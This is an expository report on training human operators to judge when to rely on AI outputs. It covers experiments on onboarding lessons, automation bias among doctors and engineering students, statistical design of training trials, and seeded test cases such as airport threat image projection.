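Choosing practice cases requires a model of how an operator decides. In the model, she either uses the AI's answer or relies on her own judgement, and she starts with a habit about when to do each. After training, she compares each new case with the practice cases she remembers. If one is similar enough, she does what she learned from it. If several are, she combines their lessons by a vote in which the more similar cases count for more. If none is, she follows her original habit.

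A lesson's radius is how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If a guard learns that the classifier mistook a tarpaulin for an intruder behind an unlit warehouse, she might apply the lesson only to tarpaulins, or to all unlit areas, or to everything that happens at night. Mozannar and colleagues based this idea on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar experiences.

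The model assumes that practice affects only people's decisions about when to rely on the AI, not their skill at the task itself. That is reasonable for experienced operators, but beginners are likely to improve at the task as well.

The best set of practice cases is the one that minimizes

*L*(*D*) = Σ *l*(*M*(*z*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ; *D*), *y*ᵢ).

*D* is the set of practice cases with their radii. For each past case *i*, *z*ᵢ is what the person sees, *a*ᵢ is the AI's output and *y*ᵢ is the right answer. *M* is the model's prediction of her decision after she learns *D*, and *l* is the penalty if that decision is wrong. The method predicts what she would decide in each past case after the training and adds up the penalties for her mistakes.

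Trying every possible set would take too long, so the software uses a greedy method. At each step, it tries every past case with every possible radius, calculates how much each pair would reduce the total penalty, and adds the pair that reduces it most, until the set is large enough. Another setting controls what share of the cases within a radius must call for the same action, so that the lesson is consistent.

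A daytime case would not help the guard, because it would teach her to trust the classifier by day, which she already does. A case from an unlit area, with a radius that covers all unlit areas and nothing else, removes 120 errors. Widening the radius to all night-time flags would remove only 115, because it would include floodlit areas, where she is slightly worse than the classifier. The software therefore picks the unlit case with the smaller radius. After that, no other case reduces her total errors.

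A guard who distrusts the classifier everywhere would need different practice. She starts with 220 errors, and a daytime case that taught her to rely on the classifier would remove 60 of them. Two guards may therefore need different training, which a standard course cannot offer.

### What the guard might learn instead

The software sets a radius, but the guard decides how far to apply the lesson. The table is based on the assumption that errors are spread evenly among the flags from unlit areas.

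| What she concludes | Errors per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 275 |
| The classifier is unreliable in the unlit car park when it rains (50 flags) | 255 |
| The classifier is unreliable in unlit areas at night | 155 |
| The classifier is unreliable at night | 160 |
| The classifier is unreliable | 220 |

In this example, a lesson that is slightly too broad loses almost none of the benefit of training, while one that is much too narrow loses nearly all of it. Complete distrust is better than complete trust but achieves less than half of the possible gain.

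To help people find the right boundary, the method teaches each case in four stages. The person first decides the case. She then learns the right answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on the AI. Next, she sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the region where the lesson applies and one just outside it, along with words typical of the region. Finally, she writes her own rule.

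In the researchers' experiment, for instance, the AI wrongly answered a practice question about which of two plant genera was native to more continents. It was also wrong on a contrasting question about the chemistry of citrus fruit, but right on one about an aquifer in Nebraska. The sample rule in Mozannar and colleagues' paper is "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography." For the guard, the contrasting images might show an unlit fence and the floodlit gate next to it.

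So far the example has counted all errors equally, which could be a serious mistake. When the guard follows the classifier, all of her errors are wasted patrols. When she judges for herself, she may also dismiss a real intruder. Suppose that her 80 errors in unlit areas consist of 50 wasted patrols and 30 missed intruders, compared with 200 wasted patrols and no missed intruders if she trusts every flag. If a missed intruder is more than five times as bad as a wasted patrol, the lesson does more harm than good. The penalty *l* can reflect this, but someone has to set it before the software chooses the cases. (Installing more floodlights might help more than any training.)

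### What the method needs to know

The greedy method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If every case within a chosen radius calls for the same action, then

*L*(chosen set) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*(best set) + (1/*e*) × *L*(no teaching).

Since 1 − 1/*e* is about 0.63, the chosen cases achieve at least 63 per cent of the reduction in errors that the best set of the same size would. If the best set would leave the guard making 155 errors, the chosen cases would leave at most 199. But the guarantee holds only if the person learns exactly as the model assumes.

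Mozannar and colleagues also simulated learners who are more accurate than the AI on average but tend to trust it too much. Without teaching, the learners' accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below what it would have been if they had always made the better choice between the AI and themselves. With 30 practice cases, the gap fell to 6.4 points. It was only slightly larger, at 6.9 points, if the software did not know the learners' initial habits, but it was 13.5 points if the software did not know which kinds of case they judged well.

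To choose practice cases this way, an organisation therefore has to measure how accurate its operators are without the AI, and on which cases. These measurements can be rough, since the estimated error rates in the simulations could be off by as much as 25 percentage points without a noticeable loss.

### The first user study

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let an AI answer for them. The researchers simulated this AI because they had found only a few small areas in which a real one tended to fail. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

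One group of 50 people studied nine practice cases chosen by the method. Another 50 studied cases chosen with LIME, an existing technique that identifies the words that most influence a model's output. The remaining 50 had no practice cases. Everyone then answered 15 questions, of which the AI had answered 7 correctly. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

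| | New method | LIME | No practice cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| When people answered for themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| When they used the AI's answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Overall, people who had practised with the new method did no better than people who had not practised. However, the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and those who had practised could not. The practice may have helped about as much as seeing the answer, or it may not have helped at all. Telling which would have required a group that neither practised nor saw the answer.

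The middle row suggests that the training taught people when to answer for themselves. The bottom row is harder to interpret. People who could see the AI's answer may have chosen it whenever it matched their own, to save the effort of entering it, and matching answers are more likely to be right.

Without looking at the test scores, the researchers checked whether the rules each participant wrote identified the topics correctly. The rules did so for 25 of the 50 people trained with the new method, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Of the other 25 people trained with the new method, 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow or that concerned the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8 on the test and the others 53.5. This doesn't prove that the rules helped, because attentive people may both write better rules and give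 better answers.

Even an accurate rule had little influence on when people used the AI. The simulated AI was either always right or always wrong on a topic, so people who applied accurate rules could have scored close to 100 on the practised-topic questions where they used its answer. They scored 53.4. Using the AI for every question would have given 46.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their own rules were on the screen next to the question, so forgetting them does not explain the result.

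The method can also teach misplaced trust. The researchers warn that someone could teach workers any pattern of reliance on the AI by fabricating its answers in the practice cases. An organisation that buys its training from the vendor should therefore check the practice cases against its own records.

### Letting software write the rules

Half of the participants had drawn the wrong lesson, so some of the same researchers developed IntegrAI, a method in which people no longer have to work out the rule themselves (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). The method has four steps.

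Before any training, the researchers record how people decide without the AI and when they rely on it, rather than guessing at these habits.

Next, the software looks for regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which people's reliance should change. It converts each case into a list of numbers so that similar cases have similar numbers, and includes the AI's output. It then searches for the region with the largest gain,

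*G* = Σ [loss with the current habit − loss with the recommended action],

added up over the cases in the region. For the guard who trusts everything, the gain from judging unlit areas for herself is 200 − 80, or 120. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases must call for the same action. The software adds one region at a time and recalculates the gains after each.

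A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then receives short descriptions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it, and summarizes how the two groups differ. The software tests the summary by finding the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model then revises the summary using these counterexamples as well.

One region in a collection of road images showed empty highways at night. The first summary mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because captions rarely mention what is absent. A busy city street at night then served as a counterexample, and after two rounds the summary included the uncongested road. In another test, on pictures of apples, the software described the region as "fruit" without examples from outside the region and as "apple" with them.

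In the last step, teaching, people first do a few tasks without the AI. They then read a card that lists the system's inputs, outputs, training data and purpose, along with its accuracy overall and for particular kinds of case. In each lesson, they decide a case and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the case's region, the recommended action, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

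The guard would read that when the classifier flags something in an unlit area at night, it is right about 33 per cent of the time and guards are right about 73 per cent of the time, and that she should judge these flags herself. She would no longer have to guess what a tarpaulin behind a warehouse had in common with other mistakes.

### Did it help?

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on a task in which people judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The AI was Faster R-CNN, an object detector. The researchers used data from 25 people to find ten regions, then recruited 50 people for each of four experimental groups. Participants judged 20 images, and those who did the task in two ways judged 20 each way.

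| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, without lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% |
| People with AI, without lessons but with advice on the screen | 81.4% |
| People with AI, after IntegrAI lessons and with advice on the screen | 79.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with people who used the AI without them. This difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042), and no other difference from that group was significant. People who had taken the lessons were also quicker, taking 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8. Everyone had read the card, so the gain was in addition to whatever the card contributed. The card included fairly specific information, such as that the AI was right on 90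 per cent of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62 per cent of those with one to four.

The simpler lessons used regions found by a different method and gave people feedback without describing the region. These lessons had no significant effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the gain from the IntegrAI lessons was not just due to practice. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that lessons help than that they help because of how IntegrAI chooses and describes regions.

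Whenever an image belonged to a region, the screen showed the rule for that region as advice. People who had taken the lessons did slightly worse with this advice than without it. They also used the AI's answer on 66.5 per cent of images, compared with 25.5 per cent without the advice. They may have been following the advice instead of looking at the image. A reminder might have been expected to help, because participants in the earlier study had ignored their own rules.

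A second experiment found no benefit from the lessons. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that also gave a one-sentence explanation. They were right 75.0 per cent of the time without lessons and 74.4 per cent with them. Participants who saw advice on the screen but had no lessons were right 69.8 per cent of the time, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10).

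The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was right 72.9 per cent of the time and people alone only 52.8 per cent, so there were fewer questions on which people should have overruled it. GPT-3.5's explanations also often included a statement that it could not answer the question, so people did not need a lesson to know when to be careful.

The participants in both studies were online workers, and both AI systems are now old. Newer systems may make mistakes that are harder to teach. IntegrAI depends on finding groups of similar cases in which the AI does badly compared with people, and even in 2021 the researchers found few such groups in a good question-answering system. If a better classifier's remaining mistakes are scattered, no short rule will describe them. Before designing lessons, an organisation can test whether the groups found in one half of its records still have high error rates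 in the other half. If they do, it could give the card to all new operators and the lessons to a random half, then compare decisions made with and without the lessons.

### When no outcome settles who was right

Both of these methods need the right answer to every past case. In some work, such as at the Allegheny County hotline, nobody has it. The county's screening tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that hotline workers were concerned with short-term risks to the child's safety, and *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool does not predict what its users need to know. Foster care placement also depends partly on the workers' own decision, since an investigation can lead to a removal.

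In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) therefore define good use of AI by how people reach a decision. Critical use is their term for the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI does not. This is close to the ICO's demand that operators apply an output to the individual case, but Kawakami and colleagues also tested whether people can learn critical use.

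In a randomised online experiment, participants practised screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of an AI. The practice was faster than real work, and mistakes had no consequences. Novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices' written explanations showed that they had used the narrative part of the case, which the AI did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

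The two approaches can lead to opposite judgments of the same decision. Suppose a caller reports that a four-year-old is alone in a flat tonight, but the tool shows a low score. A trainee sends an investigator, who finds the child and calls the grandmother. The child never enters foster care. If foster care is the outcome that counts, the low score was correct and the trainee made a mistake, and the methods of Mozannar and colleagues would teach her to trust low scores on similar calls. By the standard of critical use, she did well, because she acted on information the tool did not have about a danger it was not built to predict.

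In principle, Mozannar's approach allows for knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. The formula for choosing practice cases distinguishes what the person sees from what the AI sees. If the caller's account helps people make better decisions, their accuracy will reflect this, but only if the recorded outcome measures what the decision was for. IntegrAI is further limited because it finds its regions in the data available to the AI. It could not produce a rule such as "overrule a low score if the caller describes an immediate danger" unless someone added the caller's account to those data.

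Critical use also has a weakness, because its standard comes from experienced workers. If those workers share a prejudice, novices who learn to disagree with the AI in the same way will share it too. The experiment shows that novices can learn a pattern of disagreement quickly, but it does not show that this makes children safer. There is some reason to trust the pattern in Allegheny, because experienced workers there noticed many of the scores that were too low.

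Training may also be the wrong remedy when a tool predicts the wrong thing. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes a project to design training with hotline workers and anticipates that the work will reveal a need for a fundamentally different kind of tool.

Many jobs involve both kinds of question. A benefits caseworker must decide whether a claimant's stated income is correct, which payslips can settle, and perhaps whether the claimant made a mistake in good faith, which may never be certain. For questions about income, trainers can choose practice cases by how they affect trainees' errors and mark the answers right or wrong. For questions about good faith, they can choose cases where the file contains something the classifier lacked and mark the reasoning, checking whether the caseworker found it, judged its importance sensibly, and gave a reason the claimant could respond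 to.

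## Does training make operators better at handling wrong referrals?

Training can help operators catch an AI's mistakes, at least for a few hours, but few studies have tested whether it also does harm. The clearest evidence comes from a simulated control room, where people who had seen the software fail became better at noticing failures of the same kind. Three recent trials with doctors in Pakistan can't be used to measure the effect of training, because every doctor in them had taken a course.

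### What a test of training has to count

To find out what a course achieves, researchers need to randomly assign people to take it or not. Otherwise the trained group may do better only because careful people signed up. Both groups must judge the same mix of right and wrong AI outputs. Researchers must also measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, since a course can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

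Suppose a bank tests two courses for its fraud analysts. Without training, analysts uphold 80 per cent of both right and wrong flags. One course consists of alarming stories about AI failures, and analysts who take it uphold only 40 per cent of both. The other teaches analysts to gather evidence that the classifier lacked, and those who take it still uphold 80 per cent of right flags but only 40 per cent of wrong ones. The table shows how many of 100 flags each group would judge correctly.

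| Flags in the test | No training | Alarming stories | Evidence gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 68 | 44 | 76 |
| 15 right, 85 wrong | 29 | 57 | 63 |

If every flag in the test is wrong, the two courses look equally good, and both seem to triple the analysts' accuracy. If most flags are right, the test shows that the alarming stories do harm. A realistic mix would not show this at this bank, where only 15 per cent of flags are right, because the stories nearly double overall accuracy there even though analysts dismiss 9 out of 15 frauds, up from 3.

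A more informative measure is the share of right flags people uphold minus the share of wrong flags they uphold. This difference is 0 without training, 0 after the alarming stories and 40 percentage points after the course on evidence, whatever the mix of cases. A bank that only wants its analysts to pursue fewer flags can raise the classifier's threshold instead of paying for a course.

It also helps if people judge some cases without the AI. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a course made people better at using the AI or just better at the job.

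### Trained doctors with good and bad advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and colleagues ran the three Pakistani trials. Doctors diagnosed written cases, and some or all of them could consult advice from a version of ChatGPT. Graders scored the diagnoses the doctors considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The AI gave advice on every case instead of flagging particular ones, so the trials are more about wrong advice in general than about flags.

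One of them, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has appeared in the journal *Nature Health*, according to LUMS. The trial recruited 60 doctors. It required them to have at least 10 hours of instruction, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers, according to Veeva's copy of its registry entry, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. The trial then randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without access to GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, doctors averaged 71.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 42.6 per cent without it, and the two groups took about the same amount of time.

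Qazi and colleagues conclude that this underlines the need for AI education. But both groups had that education, so the trial measures how much GPT-4o helps doctors who have already been taught about AI. GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Those doctors may have dismissed some of its correct answers, asked it the wrong questions, or not asked it at all.

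*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 American doctors that did not require a course. A language model raised their median score only from 74 to 76 per cent, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Pakistani doctors, who took a course, gained much more, but comparing the trials can't isolate the course's effect because the doctors, the models and the starting points all differed. The Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve, and even with GPT-4o they scored slightly lower than the Americans did without AI.

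*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined wrong advice directly. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Doctors were free to ignore the AI, and about 70 per cent in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal summary service.

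Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given partly false advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors affected half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1 per cent in the group given partly false advice.

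So 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. It is hard to tell how many of them were misled, because the trial had no group without AI. A doctor who spotted every false suggestion and worked those cases out alone would still lack the good advice that the other group had. In the trial with 58 doctors, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Losing that benefit on half of the cases would lower scores by about 14 points, which is the whole of the observed difference. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trials had different doctors and possibly different cases. Still, the result is compatible with anything from very little over-reliance to widespread over-reliance.

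To measure the course itself, Qazi and colleagues would have needed to give sound and partly false advice to untrained doctors as well. The effect of training on the handling of errors is then

(trained doctors' loss from false advice) − (untrained doctors' loss from false advice).

Trained doctors in the trial lost 14.0 points, but the effect of the course depends on how many points they would have lost without it, which the trial did not measure. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, the course prevented 11 points of loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 10, it added 4. Researchers could make this comparison by using a waiting list and testing half of the applicants before the course and half after it.

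### Cues on the screen for doctors who already had training

The most recent of the three trials, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again used six cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. The AI was ChatGPT-5.1, and all 72 doctors had AI training. Next to the advice, half of the doctors also saw an accuracy cue, which stated how well ChatGPT performs on a standard set of medical questions, and a numerical rating of the advice for that case, with a traffic light whose colour matched the rating. The rating shown was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

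The doctors who saw both the accuracy cue and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they always saw the two together, we can't tell which one helped. The accuracy cue is the same for every case, so by itself it can't help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The traffic light can, because it adds the opinions of three more AI systems. The doctors may therefore have received better information without becoming better at judging it. We also can't tell from the overall score whether they rejected more false advice, accepted more sound advice, or both.

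The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so another model that could produce the right diagnosis could easily have detected them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may well make it too, and the light would stay green.

### Seeing the software fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, Berlin Institute of Technology, 2008) compared two ways of preparing people. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. When something broke, software raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check all of this by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappeared after 10 seconds, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

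Twenty-four students took part, and the analysis covered 23. They first practised finding faults by hand in a session of about four hours. On another day they learned to use the software, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail and that they should check it. The software then handled all ten practice faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had detected. The experiment compares a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure.

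A 100-minute test followed, with 14 faults. The software handled the first nine correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already experienced missed faults. The students who had experienced missed faults had also been checking more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

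When the software missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent failing to notice. By then, the other students had learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test. The benefit of the training was that it prepared people for the first miss, which in a hospital could be an undetected cancer.

For the last fault, the software raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms had learned to watch only for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. People who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't look for faults more when the software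 raised no alarm.

For an operator, a wrong diagnosis is like a false flag, and a missed alarm is like a case the AI should have flagged but didn't. If trainers show mammogram readers only the AI's false marks, they shouldn't expect the readers to search unmarked images more carefully. The practice cases have to include both false marks and cancers the AI missed.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the same simulation. All had received a warning and passed a test of finding faults by hand. The software gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen the software fail before, 9 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

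The students' trust in the software recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Those who had seen a failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent among the others, and took no longer. This is encouraging because the checking did not depend on lasting distrust. However, the early failure happened during operation, not in training. People might take a failure less seriously if they know a trainer arranged it.

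Far more people followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues than in this one, even among those with only a warning. The students' preparation may be one reason, since students who can reliably find a fault by hand know which readings to check and what they should be. In the earlier experiment, students checked only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average.

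In the later experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three, for example, said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. A trainer who only checks whether people open the right records would miss these errors. A better test would be to ask people to state what a record contains before they decide.

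A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, nevertheless concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is too pessimistic if it means that training makes no difference, but no training eliminates the bias. Even students who had seen failures made some of the same mistakes.

When a student in the simulation ordered the wrong repair, the fault remained, so the mistake became obvious within about a minute. Many operators don't get feedback that quickly. A fraud analyst who releases a payment may hear about the loss weeks later, or never. Operators in such jobs can't rely on the work itself for experience of failure, so they have to get it from past cases with known outcomes. The students were also new to the system, and the experiments did not count how often they rejected correct diagnoses.

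### Lessons about AI in general

A course on how AI works is cheaper than practice with a particular system, because an organisation can use the same course for everyone. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, tested short tutorials in a randomised experiment with a control group that received no tutorial. Some tutorials were interactive, and some covered the specific model people would use. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, in cases where they could do better than the model. The tutorials did not change how much people who were poor at the task relied on the model.

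Teaching beginners the job may help them more than teaching them about AI, because someone who knows the AI may be wrong still needs a better answer. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this, as the better-prepared students caught more wrong diagnoses.

Hospitals have begun to train staff in the rules for AI as well. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 87 nurses at a Romanian hospital whose software flags patients at risk of getting worse. Thirty-seven of the nurses had attended a course of at least four hours on the EU's AI Act, data protection and hospital policy within the previous two years. Auditors examined ten of each nurse's responses to the software and checked whether the nurse had followed the hospital's procedure in all ten. Among other things,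 the procedure required nurses to record that they had verified the output and to report any implausible output.

Of the nurses who had taken the course, 70.3 per cent followed the procedure in full, compared with 36.0 per cent of the others, an odds ratio of about 4.2. Because the nurses had not been randomly assigned to the course, the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike in age, qualifications and other respects. This reduced the odds ratio to 2.0, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 4.9, so the weighted data are compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit.

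Nurses who scored higher on a test of the relevant law were more likely to follow the procedure, even after adjustment. But they took the test after the audited period, so the knowledge may not have come first. Conscientious nurses may also simply do better at both the test and the procedure. The audit measured documentation rather than judgement, so a nurse could dismiss a correct alert and still pass by recording that she had verified it.

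### What each kind of preparation changed

The table covers only comparisons in which people with a particular kind of preparation worked alongside people without it. It includes the road-image experiment by Mozannar and colleagues.

| Study | Preparation | Compared with | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Yin | Interactive tutorial on the model | No tutorial | Over-reliance fell among people good at the task | Reliance among people poor at it |
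| Bahner and colleagues | Warning and experience of missed faults | Warning alone | More people noticed the next missed fault | Acceptance of a wrong diagnosis |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Warning and experience of a wrong diagnosis | Warning alone | Fewer people accepted another wrong diagnosis | Time spent checking |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Card and lessons on the AI's weak spots | Card alone | Accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points | In a separate test with exam questions, accuracy |

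Everyone in the two Berlin experiments received a warning, yet many were still unprepared for the first failure. Similarly, the fact-checkers who saw repeated warnings on their screens still followed the AI's wrong verdicts. Because the Berlin experiments had no unwarned group, they can't show what a warning achieves on its own.

Experiencing failures had the largest effects, but only on the kind of failure that people had experienced. Lessons about a system's weak spots might help with more kinds of failure, because people can learn when to check as well as what to check for. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task, so comparing figures from different studies is weak evidence of which is better. In principle, training could combine them by using the AI's past mistakes as both the experience and the lesson.

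None of these experiments shows whether training still has an effect a week later. Bahner and colleagues tested students for 100 minutes on the day of the training, and Reichenbach and colleagues followed theirs for about two hours after the early failure. The Romanian nurses had taken their course up to two years before, but we can't separate the effect of the course from the differences between the people who took it.

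### How large a fair trial has to be

Small trials can easily miss a useful effect of training or the harm that comes with it. Suppose untrained operators accept 40 per cent of wrong outputs, and an organisation would find a course worthwhile if it cut this to 30 per cent. A trial would need about 356 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each group, trained and untrained, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

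Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's decisions is *r*, the required number of decisions rises to

356 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*].

If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 and each person sees three wrong outputs, as in the Pakistani trials, each group needs about 142 people making 427 decisions in total. With 20 wrong outputs per person, each group needs only about 52 people, but the total rises to about 1,032 decisions. Recruiting experienced operators is usually harder than finding more past cases, so longer tests with fewer people will often be more practical.

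The test should also include correct outputs, about as many as wrong ones if the organisation wants to detect a similar increase in under-reliance. As with balanced practice cases, operators should be told beforehand that the mix is artificial. Half of each group could take the test straight after the course and the other half three months later, all on cases they haven't seen. This would show whether the effect lasts, and nobody would get extra practice from taking the test twice.

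## What keeps handling correct after the training ends?

An operator who does well in a test right after a course may do worse a few months later. True cases can be so rare that she stops expecting them, and she may learn the outcome of a decision late or never. Her workload may grow, the developers may replace the classifier she learned about, and the skill she uses to check it may fade. Organisations can detect some of this decline by placing seeded cases, which have known answers, in an operator's normal queue, but retraining fixes only part of it.

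### Rare cases are easy to miss

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for this effect in experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each mammogram carried a fictitious name and went to one radiologist, and nobody reported recognising one. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

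In their normal work, the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers (15 of 50). In the session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed earlier, and at least one found each of the other 8. They also raised more false alarms in that session (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance.

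Both the setting and the share of cancers changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated when they think the patients are real. But people may be more willing to recommend a recall when they know it will not frighten anyone.

Demanding stronger evidence for a rare event does more harm than good in cancer screening, where a missed cancer is more serious than a false alarm. It would be sensible if the two errors were equally serious.

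A classifier's flags may reduce this problem for people who review flagged cases and worsen it for people who review unflagged ones. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of all payments are fraudulent, but 15 per cent of flagged ones are, so an analyst who sees only flagged payments meets fraud fairly often. Only about 1 in 940 unflagged payments is fraudulent. If the effect works there as it does in mammography, people who review unflagged cases will need the most help to stay alert.

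### Losing the skill to work without AI

Operators who use AI every day may lose some of the skill they need to check it. The evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked suspected adenomas on the video, and in 40.4 per cent without it. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors started using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

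That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational and only compared two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. A hospital could learn more by giving the software to randomly chosen doctors first and regularly testing everyone without it. Using recorded videos for the tests would avoid depriving any patient of the software's help.

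Human review of flags adds little if reviewers lose the ability to judge a case themselves. Some loss of skill is acceptable when a tool is highly reliable. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators rarely make mistakes. But organisations pay people to review flags because their classifiers are not that reliable.

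### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used seeded cases to keep security officers alert and to measure how well they search, a method called threat image projection. While officers check X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. To look real, the added image has to match the colours and sharpness of the X-ray and allow for whatever overlaps the weapon. When officers report the weapon, they immediately see a message that it was fictional.

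The software records each officer's hit rate, the share of fictional threats that the officer finds. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they can return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

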